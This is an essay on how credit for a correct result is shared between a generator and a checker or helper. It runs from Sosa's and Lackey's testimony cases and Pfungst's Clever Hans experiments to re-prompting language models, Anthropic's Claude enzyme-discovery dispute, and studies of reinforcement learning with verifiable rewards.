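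The river example seems right about who saved the child. It is less helpful about Morris, because the river has no ability to rescue people that could compete with the rescuer's, whereas the stranger knows where the tower is, and that knowledge makes the directions correct. Riggs answers that credit isn't a contest, and that Morris did no less because the stranger did more. This is fair, but it leaves open how much someone must do to deserve credit. Fiona seems to have done more than Morris, and by most accounts she hasn't done enough.

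Sosa proposes partial credit. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass exercises his own skill, but the success is also due to the team's wider competence. Likewise, someone who learns from testimony gets some of the credit, and a larger social group gets the rest. Partial credit implies that Fiona knows too, which Sosa accepts, at least in a basic sense of "know". Roddy doesn't get even partial credit, because his eyesight doesn't explain why his belief is correct.

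Lackey doubts both halves of this. Morris seems more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team or into the crowd, but has no idea that the player who catches the ball is well placed. And if Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, he would have formed a false belief even though the society was the same. This suggests that the credit belongs to the particular stranger he asked rather than to a social competence.

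Lackey also has a counterexample to the claim that partial credit is sufficient for knowledge. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day, her roommate Catherine secretly removes a negation sign as a joke. After the second day, Catherine adds one somewhere else. The two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Isabella deserves a good deal of credit for it because she did nearly all of the work competently. But Lackey thinks Isabella doesn't know the conclusion, because the changes cancelled out by luck.

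This seems to refute the simple version of the partial credit reply. Pritchard's theory does better, since Isabella's belief isn't safe. It could also count Morris as knowing, if his contribution is significant enough. Pritchard says this about Jenny, his own version of the visitor, who he thinks deserves significant credit but not most of it. But in the first invented city, Morris's discrimination raised his success rate only from 90% to 95%. The debate continues. For example, in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, Ólafsson (2024) tries to keep knowledge and credit connected by describing ways of passing on knowledge that don't require speaker and hearer to act jointly.

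We can say who gets the credit in the stricter sense without waiting for the result. Morris may well know where the tower is, but he is right mainly because of the stranger's ability. If the friend holds up OWL and tells the typist that it is the answer, she can know it in the same way, without having worked it out.

### When the repair never fails

Catherine's jokes cancelled out only once, but Shepherd quotes a 2015 case from Lisa Miracchi in which two errors cancel every time. Fred is away for a month and, as a joke, tells George each day the opposite of what happened. George is supposed to pass the news on to Creola, but as a joke of his own he always tells her the opposite of what Fred said. Creola trusts George and so has true beliefs about Fred's trip.

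Miracchi adds that if Creola had been more suspicious, she would have noticed subtle signs that George was lying and would have believed falsehoods. Creola's ordinary competence at learning from what people say therefore helps explain why she believes the truth. But Miracchi denies that Creola knows it, and calls such cases systematic Gettier cases because bad luck and then good luck affect a process that otherwise works normally.

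Shepherd adapts one of Sosa's cases to make a similar one about action. Robin, an accomplished archer, shoots at a target around a bend. Unknown to him, a strange wind there will push the arrow off course, and then the arrow's tail will graze a tree, which will knock it back on course. The arrow hits the target.

Sosa doesn't think this shot is apt. He admits that Robin hits the target because of his competence in one sense, since a badly aimed arrow would have missed. But he requires the success to "manifest" the competence, a term he doesn't define further because he thinks we recognise manifestation by intuition. He compares the shot to a fragile glass that is about to smash on the floor when it is destroyed by a ray strong enough to shatter an iron dumbbell. The glass's breaking doesn't manifest its fragility.

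The comparison is good, but it doesn't help us decide new cases, because "manifest" means nearly the same thing as the "right way" that causal theorists of action were trying to explain.

Shepherd thinks that our intuitions about Robin are misleading because we imagine that the wind could easily have blown differently. If it could have, Robin was lucky and didn't hit the target intentionally. But if the wind and the tree always do the same thing, they are just part of how things work around that bend, and he did hit it intentionally. It doesn't matter that he can't intervene once the arrow has gone, or that he doesn't know how it gets there, because many ordinary actions have stages like that.

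This seems right about the wind and the tree, but reliability can't be all that matters for credit. Suppose a skilled archer hits the target eight times out of ten in still air and a beginner hits it once. Now a steady wind pushes every arrow a metre to the right, and a helper with a powerful fan pushes it a metre to the left. Both archers score the same as before. The helper has become part of their circumstances, much as the assistant who held the broken wires became part of the patient's, and the difference between their scores is still due to skill.

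Another helper steers every arrow into the target, wherever it was heading. This is just as reliable, but both archers now hit ten out of ten, and neither archer's skill explains the result. If the helper steers each arrow to whichever target the archer has in mind, the archer still decides where it goes. On Shepherd's account, which requires behaviour to match a person's plans flexibly, she may hit the target intentionally. She would deserve credit for picking the target but not for marksmanship.

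So a helper who always repairs the error can be part of the archer's circumstances only if the repair preserves the difference between good and bad shots. Some repairs preserve only part of that difference. A helper who can move an arrow by up to a metre will rescue most of the good archer's misses but few of the beginner's wildest ones. Many editors are like this, since they can repair a clumsy paragraph but can't do much for a book with no ideas in it.

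Fred and George are more like the fan. Together they pass on exactly what happened, because the second reversal undoes the first. If they are certain to keep doing this, Creola seems to know about the trip. She depends on them as heavily as Morris depends on the stranger, though neither of them deserves credit for informing her, since both were trying to mislead her.

### A helper who does nothing

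In 1969, Harry Frankfurt used a case in which a helper is ready to intervene but never has to. He used it to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, gives a version in which Abe is deciding whether to raise his arm. A neuroscientist with secret access to his brain will make him decide to raise it if he shows any sign of not doing so. Abe considers the matter, decides to raise it and does, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Abe couldn't have refrained, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without the neuroscientist.

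Unlike Abe's neuroscientist, Peacocke's neurophysiologist was part of the chain that led to the movement, because he carried out the patient's intention.

Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to knowledge with the example of Jones, who is very good at identifying vintages of Bordeaux. Black has put a device in Jones's head that will make her believe the next wine is a 1994 Château Margaux if she is about to judge otherwise. The wine is a 1994 Margaux and she recognises it, so the device only monitors her. Zagzebski and Comesaña agree that she knows what she is drinking. Similarly, if Temp had a working thermometer, a helper who was ready to adjust the room in case it failed would have nothing to do, and Temp would know the temperature.

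Comesaña suggests that knowledge depends on the actual sequence of events that led to the belief. But he warns against concluding that what would have happened in other situations is irrelevant. If Jones called every red wine a 1994 Margaux, she would be right this time without having any competence. To find out whether she has an ability, we have to consider what she would say about other wines, but not what Black's device would have done.

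A checker that passes the first attempt is in much the same position as the device. Suppose a mathematician submits her first proof and the checker accepts it. The checker examined the proof, as Black's device monitored Jones, but it changed nothing, and she would have submitted the same correct proof without it. It therefore gets no credit for the proof. The guarantee that the proof is correct does depend on the checker, because it would have caught a mistake if there had been one. The checker may also give her a good reason to be more confident.

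A mathematician might owe more to a checker if she relied on it in advance. She might, for example, try a riskier approach because she knows the checker will catch her errors. The checker then helps explain why she made the attempt, but the attempt still succeeds through her ability. In the same way, tightrope walkers deserve credit for crossing above a net, even those who would never have stepped onto the rope without one.

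How often the checker has nothing to reject before a success depends on the generator. If someone is right half the time and has up to five tries with a perfect checker, the first guess is right in just over half of the successes. If they are right once in a hundred tries and have up to 300, the first guess is right in only about one success in 95. In the other successes, the checker rejected at least one wrong answer first, so it is part of the reason the pair handed in a right one.

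For the typist with a day to type, OWL is the first string she types in about one success in 17,400. Her friend gets no credit for that success because there was nothing to correct, and she gets none because it was a lucky guess.

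## Clever Hans and the person who prompts until the answer is right

A person can select a generator's answers without realising it. This happened in Berlin in the early 1900s with a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, count and do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 3 and 4, he would tap seven times and put the foot back. He also answered other people, even when von Osten was not there, so deliberate signals from his owner could not be the whole explanation.

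### Pfungst's experiments

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with those it gave when nobody present did. To test reading, he held up numbered cards so that only Hans could see the numbers. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then repeated each sum knowing the result.

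| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In a spelling test, Hans had to tap out the position of each letter in a table. Pfungst knew the positions of only A and S, and Hans got only those two letters right.

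Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer was not always enough. When Hans had to give the day of the week for various dates, he was right in 4 tests out of 14, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four days. Pfungst suspected that Hans had taken his cue from the keeper. He may be right, but random tapping among seven days would be correct about twice in 14 tests.

Von Osten's own theory was that Hans could hear a questioner's inner speech. He supported it with tests in which he blocked the sound, for example with lined ear-muffs. Hans failed 19 of the 20 tests in which he supposedly couldn't hear and passed all 28 in which he could. But von Osten knew which result to expect each time. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers even when he supposedly couldn't hear. He also did just as well when Pfungst didn't put the question into words, even silently.

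Tests with blinkers showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. In 102 tests with large blinkers, he was right in 2 of the 35 where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. In the other 11, nobody could tell whether he had managed to look round the blinkers. He wore them in every test, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures.

Uncertain cases like these mattered more in earlier tests with smaller blinkers. Hans scored 24% when he definitely couldn't see the questioner and 72% when it was unclear whether he could. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see. Counted that way, Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing the questioner, which would have been remarkable.

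Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans was watching for small movements by the questioner. After setting a problem, the questioner would lean forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans would start tapping. When he reached the right number, the questioner's head would jerk up a little, and Hans would stop. Questioners made both movements involuntarily. Von Osten's movements were the smallest, and people who didn't know about the signals never saw Pfungst make them, however closely they watched.

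Two observers with stopwatches then timed the questioner's head and the horse's foot. Von Osten's movements were hard to time, and some series gave unclear results, but the head usually moved first. Pfungst estimated that Hans took about 0.3 seconds to react.

Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. If he stood upright, Hans ignored his questions, but if he bent down to write a note, Hans began to tap. Pfungst once asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

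### What Hans could do

Hans deserves credit for reading people, though that was not the ability von Osten advertised. He responded accurately to the usual head movement from up to three and a half metres away, and to movements that human onlookers missed.

Tapping took Hans through the possible answers in order, much as the typist could reach OWL by starting from AAA. The questioner decided where he stopped. Pfungst wrote, "Hans never knows in advance which tap is to be the final one." If the answer is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20, choosing it takes about 4.3 bits of information, all of which came from the questioner.

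Even the horse's mistakes often came from the questioner. If the questioner's head jerk came slightly late, Hans would tap once too often, which looked like a small arithmetic error. If the jerk came while his foot was in the air for the last tap, he might put the foot back and finish one short. A horse that was bad at adding would presumably have made more mistakes with harder sums, regardless of how the questioner moved.

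Peacocke's exclusion clause hardly applies here, because the questioners jerked their heads unintentionally, much as the climber's hands went slack. But the questioner's ability to add still explains why Hans stopped tapping at seven. So a questioner can deserve credit, in the strict sense, for a correct answer that he sincerely attributes to the horse.

### Saying "try again" to a language model

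In 2023 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, applied the Clever Hans case to language models in a column for Communications of the ACM. Suppose someone asks a model for a plan, sees that the plan is wrong and keeps prompting until the model produces a right one. Kambhampati thought the model might only be guessing while the person, who knew which answers were right, steered it without meaning to. He wrote that any credit for the resulting accuracy "belongs squarely to the human in the loop".

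Kambhampati had reason to think that the models of the time were guessing. His group had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on problems including Blocks World, in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. It solved 30% of them. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, its score fell sharply, although ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the new names. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 was mostly retrieving something like plans it had seen before.

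He proposed judging such a success by asking whether a person or a program does the re-prompting, who certifies that the final answer is correct, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again.

Automation helps because a program's messages are easier to inspect than a person's hints. But it doesn't remove the problem, because a program with an answer key can reveal more than a person who doesn't know the answer.

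The question about certification is closer to what went wrong with Hans. Someone who stops prompting when the answer is right has certified it, even if he only typed "try again". He can do this only if he knows the answer or can check it. Kambhampati adds that the method is of doubtful use when the person can do neither.

How much information the prompts give the model depends on when they arrive. Suppose a plan has 12 moves, with six possible moves at each point and only one correct sequence. There are about 2.2 billion sequences, so a blind guesser who is told only whether a whole plan is right will probably never finish. If the person instead says "no" after each wrong move, the guesser needs to try at most 72 moves in total, because the person's feedback gives away the plan one move at a time.

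"Try again" can also be a hint on its own. If a multiple-choice question has four options and the person says it only after wrong answers, a model that never repeats an answer will be right by its fourth attempt. To find out whether the phrase helps by making the model think harder, the person would have to say it after right answers too and see how often the model abandons them. Pfungst's method of having someone who doesn't know the answer ask the question would also work.

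Kambhampati's verdict seems right about a model that does no better than chance, but it is too strong for GPT-4. Even if a thousand of those 2.2 billion sequences would work, a blind guesser would find one about once in two million tries, while GPT-4 was right about once in three on real Blocks World problems. If GPT-4 gets a problem right on its second attempt, after being told only to "try again", the person has rejected one wrong plan. That explains much less of the success than the model's tendency to produce good plans, wherever that tendency came from. If the person also pointed out which block was in the way and what to do about it, they deserve more of the credit.

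### A checker in place of the questioner

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) recommends replacing the person with a program, in a design he calls LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a checker tests it against an exact description of the possible actions. If a step is impossible or the plan misses its goal, the checker sends back a criticism and the model tries again. The model supplies the ideas, and the checker guarantees that the final plans are correct, because the system outputs only plans that pass.

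In his group's tests, GPT-4 reached about 82% on Blocks World with up to 15 rounds of this feedback, but only about 10% on the version with disguised names. The checker was equally good at both, since the names don't affect it. The gap must therefore come from the generator, and it is hard to see how all the credit for the 82% could belong to the checker.

The feedback may have mattered less than one would expect. In a related study of colouring problems, Kaya Stechly and colleagues found that the content of the criticism made little difference to GPT-4's performance. Most of the improvement came from the model happening to produce a correct answer in one of its attempts and the checker identifying it, so the checker was mainly filtering answers, even though it appeared to be teaching the model.

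Kambhampati reports that in two studies by his group, performance got worse when GPT-4 checked its own plans, because the model accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. He saw no reason to assume that language models are better at checking solutions than at producing them.

The results for unaided models soon improved. In 2024 his group tested o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model from OpenAI, which works through a problem at length before answering. Without outside feedback, it solved about 98% of the Blocks World problems and about half of the disguised ones. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 problems from a planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the names still lowered its score, but by less than it had for earlier models.

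Part of the 2023 argument still holds after these results. If a person who knows the answer keeps prompting until it appears, the transcript is still poor evidence of what the model can do alone. But Kambhampati also wrote that nothing in his studies showed GPT-4 could produce executable plans autonomously, and people can no longer say the same of language models in general. o1-preview's first answer was correct on 98% of the ordinary problems, so a person would have had no reason to re-prompt it on those.

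Critics have since turned to how the newer models reach their answers. Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), cites Kambhampati's later work on the mismatch between reasoning models' chains of thought and what the models do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such models winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" on some puzzles. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute then found models solving visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts.

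A shortcut of this kind resembles what Hans did, because the model succeeds by responding to something other than what the test was meant to measure. But Hans needed a person in front of him who had already worked out the answer, whereas a model that exploits a pattern in a puzzle has found the pattern itself. The model may deserve credit for that, but its success is weak evidence that it could solve puzzles without the pattern.

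### Could the horse and the questioner add together?

*"Clever Hans" at Speed*, a post by the economist Brad DeLong that reproduces a 2026 comment by the economist Arindrajit Dube, offers a more generous reading of the case. On this reading, Hans couldn't do sums by himself, but he was part of a larger system that could. Its other parts were the floor, the air that carried the sound of his hoof, and a person whose excitement at the right number of taps served as the test of accuracy. According to the post, language models with tools around them work the same way but much faster, so they do well wherever a test is quick and takes few resources.

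Pfungst's addition experiment counts against this reading of Hans. When he and von Osten each whispered a number to the horse, the system contained both numbers and two men who could add. It still got only 3 of 31 sums right, because it could add only when one of the people in it had already worked out the sum.

The questioner could add without the horse, so removing one of them shows who contributed what, which it doesn't for a guesser and her checker. Without Hans, von Osten would still have known that 3 and 4 make 7. Hans contributed a way of announcing the answer, and a metronome that stopped when someone's head moved would have done this equally well.

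The post is more convincing about language models, mainly because they are unlike Hans. A programmer may be able to test whether a program works without being able to write it. The test is then like the padlock rather than the friend who knows the answer is OWL, and the model supplies something the rest of the system lacks. A metronome could not replace the model, because there are far too many possible programs to go through in order. In that case, it makes sense to say the pair can do something neither could do alone.

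### Claude and the enzyme system

In science, often nobody knows the answer beforehand, so steering is harder to recognise. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model, Claude, had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in which a stretch of DNA repeats resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, likewise wrote that the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own.

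Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then chose 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. Anthropic says that people contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, and that the agents judged for themselves which candidates were interesting. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

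Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much of this was Claude's work. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that research. Mestre told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

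If Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's drafts, Mestre would deserve much of the credit for noticing it, just as the programmer who thought of a pun on Block's tape deserves the credit for the pun. But Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

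Von Osten knew the answers, but if Anthropic's scientists had never heard of this system, they could not have led the agents straight to it. The scientists could still have told the agents where to look. A prompt asking for repeats beside reverse transcriptases would have given away much of the discovery, while one asking only for unusual enzymes would have left most of it to Claude.

Recul quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who says such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their background shows that the team had the expertise to steer the search, but not that they used it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives Claude more credit, because the agents took a broad direction and used their own judgement about what mattered in the data.

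According to Anthropic, the agents also did most of the selecting, discarding more than 99% of the 3,500 candidate systems before writing their reports. If people then picked one of 20 reports to follow up, their choice supplied at most about 4.3 bits of information, as much as a questioner gave Hans for a number up to 20. That figure would be too low if the team had run many earlier searches with different prompts and announced only the one that worked.

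The exact prompt and a record of every search would settle much of this. Someone could also repeat Pfungst's experiment by asking people who know nothing about these enzymes to write new prompts for the same version of Claude, then checking whether it finds the system again.

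## A learner trained on a checker's verdicts

Von Osten tested Hans and, for years, rewarded the horse's right answers with bread and carrots. The rewards taught Hans to watch the head of anyone who asked him a question, even a stranger who had never fed him, but they did not teach him to add.

A selector's verdicts can therefore be used to pick out outputs, as when the typist's friend keeps OWL and throws the other strings away. They can also change the generator's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to produce one output rather than another. Filtering doesn't make the typist better at puzzles, but if her friend marks her answers to hundreds of puzzles and she learns from the marks, she may be able to solve new ones without his help.

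What she learns depends on how she uses the marks. She might only become a good judge of other people's answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model to rate correct routes through a network above incorrect ones. A correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the model ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a correct route itself. They also proved that a model can become an accurate judge while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny chance can stay tiny.

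### Taking the checker away

One way to find out whose ability explains a success is to remove the checker and see what the generator can still do. The typist whose output was only filtered goes back to blind guessing, while the typist trained on the checker's verdicts carries on as before. The test gets both of these cases right, but in other cases it can lead us to give the generator too much or too little credit.

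Someone can pass the test without having the ability. If the friend tells the typist that the answer is OWL and then leaves, she can keep handing in OWL for that puzzle. Block's conversation machine also passes, since it still works perfectly after its programmers have died. The test therefore has to use new puzzles as well as remove the friend.

Someone who has the ability can also fail without help. An archer without a bow hits nothing, and many people who can do long division need paper for it. It is therefore useful to also give the same help to someone with no skill. A beginner with the archer's bow still misses, but with the friend beside her, any random typist does as well as ours. So skill is needed to explain the archer's success with the bow, but not the typist's success with the friend.

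The removal test is harder to apply to skills that fade. A violinist might play in tune as long as a teacher corrects her every week, but drift out of tune within a few months of her last lesson. It seems better to say that she had the ability and lost it, because when she plays a concert while she is still taking lessons, the teacher is at home and her own ear and fingers explain why the notes are right. A test a year after the last lesson would suggest that the skill was the teacher's. The test therefore has to come soon after the removal. How soon is partly a matter of degree, since another pupil might need correcting every few minutes.

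### Dretske on learning and design

The removal test shows that an ability is now in the learner, but not how it got there. Fred Dretske thought that the history mattered. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked when a system's internal states explain its behaviour because of what they indicate. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, which closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. Dretske called the drop in temperature the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace came on when it did. He distinguished it from the structuring cause, which explains why a bent strip turns on the furnace instead of opening the garage door. Here the structuring cause is an engineer, who connected the strip to the furnace because they knew it indicated the temperature.

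Learning can do this without an engineer. Dretske later gave the example of a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids anything that looks like a monarch. Some state of the bird's brain indicates the monarch's wing pattern, and that state came to control the bird's behavior because of what it indicated when the bird fell ill. Dretske concluded that the bird now avoids these butterflies for a reason of its own, whereas the only reasons behind the thermostat's behavior are its engineer's.

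But a laboratory that rewards a pigeon for pecking at red lights also seems to decide what the pigeon will do, much as the engineer decides what the strip will do. Dretske can reply that a trainer chooses what to reward, not which internal state comes to control the behavior as a result. Von Osten chose to reward correct sums, but Hans did not learn to add, because the state that came to control his behavior was one that indicated head movements.

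Daniel Dennett objected that it should not matter how an animal's wiring came to fit the world. If an engineer built a second bird exactly like the first, it would avoid monarchs just as well. This kind of duplication really happens with language models. A company can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines, and the copies have never learned anything. Dretske could answer that the original's learning still explains how the copies work, since whoever copied the file didn't need to know what any state inside it indicated. This seems right about copies, but Dennett's point is stronger against anyone who would make learning a requirement for credit, because a pocket calculator's ability to multiply explains its right answers even though it has learned nothing.

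### Sober and Neander

Dretske grouped instincts with the thermostat. Some moths inherit wiring that makes them dive when they hear a bat. Dretske followed Sober in holding that natural selection explains why there are so many moths with this wiring but not why any particular moth has it.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober gives the example of a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. The school admitted only children who already could. Its admissions policy explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but to explain why Sam can, we have to look at what happened to Sam.

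Karen Neander replied in 1988 that this overlooks what selection does over many rounds. Suppose a useful trait requires two mutations, and the second occurs in one in a million births among animals that already have the first. If 100 animals with the first mutation are born each generation, the chance that the second will appear in a given generation is one in 10,000. If selection spreads the first mutation until a million such animals are born each generation, the chance is 63%. Selection has then made the second mutation much more likely to arise, which is more than sorting variants that would have arisen anyway.

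Someone who agrees with Sober can accept this about populations but deny it about individuals. Defenders of his view often add that an organism could not have had different parents, so past selection affected whether it exists but not which traits it has.

Sober's view fits a filtered guesser, because the selector only decides which outputs to let through. Neander's argument applies once the guesser learns from the verdicts, because what the checker accepts then changes what the guesser is likely to produce later. The point about parents doesn't apply here, because the same learner exists throughout the training. If Sam learned to read between six and eight because of a teacher's corrections, those corrections help explain why Sam can read.

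Part of Sober's view still holds, though. A verdict comes after the attempt it judges, so it can't explain the first correct attempt of a new kind. The learner has to produce that attempt, and researchers disagree about how far training takes a language model beyond what it was already producing.

### How a language model learns from a checker

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. The result is the base model. Developers can then improve it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say eight, and a program marks each one 1 or 0, by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests on a piece of code. In a common version called GRPO, the training program then works out an advantage for each attempt:

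advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This doesn't require anyone to know which weights matter or why. The program then repeats the process with other problems.

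If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about that problem from the rewards, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight more than 99% of the time, which illustrates the part of Sober's argument that still holds.

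### One try and many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. They compared trained models with their base models on a single try and on coverage over many tries. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from that set and on the easier MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

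| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the harder problems, training nearly tripled the success rate on one try but lowered coverage by about five points. MATH500 is a partial exception, since coverage rose slightly before it fell. The researchers found much the same pattern with other models, in programming and in mathematics with pictures. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model given many tries solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

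They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that training had made those solutions more likely. They also read base-model attempts at some of the hardest problems to check that the right answers weren't just lucky, and usually found at least one attempt per problem with sound reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model however many tries each was given.

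*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) interprets the result differently, arguing that the training mainly encourages correct reasoning and not just correct final answers. If so, counting correct final answers over many tries would overstate how well the base model reasons.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model and raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3% with one try per problem. In a separate run, the base model had caught up by 256 tries, scoring 61.6% against the trained model's 61.4%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). Replacing the base model's choice at these positions, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5%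 of the gain.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain from training. The trained model also tended to write "Wait" and stop to check, but making the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its score by more than half. The trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule doesn't capture.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they had started from, all of which already reasoned at length before answering. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the allowed length or from being right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems that only the trained model solved added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang checked 144 physics problems that appeared to be of this kind by running the models again or reading the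 solutions, and confirmed only 3.5% of them.

### When training reaches further

Other experiments have found problems that the starting model could not solve in any reasonable number of tries. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a program has to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it. Their starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not improve the model, because no attempt ever passed.

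They then gave partial credit for a while, based on how many test cases a program handled correctly, before going back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved all of the test puzzles. Like the friend's marks for letters in the right place, partial credit showed the model which failures were closer to success, but the model still had to write every program.

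Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a setting in which they could check every step. They trained a model from scratch to replace short strings of letters with single letters, one rule at a time, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter. On hard problems, the step-by-step route was too long for the space allowed, so the model could succeed only by finding valid shortcuts that did several steps at once. Its initial training had not included these shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

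A version of the model trained to imitate only the attempts that had passed improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and a model that imitates the whole attempt copies that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that turn up more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. A learner can thus learn something from a checker's rejections that it would not learn from the approved outputs alone.

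The model reused its shortcuts on later problems, and some of these shortcuts combined steps it had first learned to do separately. This looks much like Neander's account, in which selection for one step makes the next more likely to arise.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simple explanation of how such jumps can happen. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that rises to about 17% (0.7⁵). They trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems the models had never solved in 128 tries, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight.

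They call these new capabilities, but a sceptic might use their own example to disagree. A model with a 0.24% chance of success will fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. So whether it "could" solve the problem before training depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. Abdulsalam and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Their model failed over 32,000 times at the two hardest levels, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 10,000.

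In the study by Cai and colleagues, ordinary training barely changed average coverage at 256 tries (down 0.5 points). Adding a few solutions written by a teacher model for problems at the edge of each model's range raised it by 9.8 points. The five models then solved 226 of the 538 problems they had failed to solve between them, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. The teacher deserves some of the credit for the improvement, since it supplied the first correct attempts, which the checker could not do.

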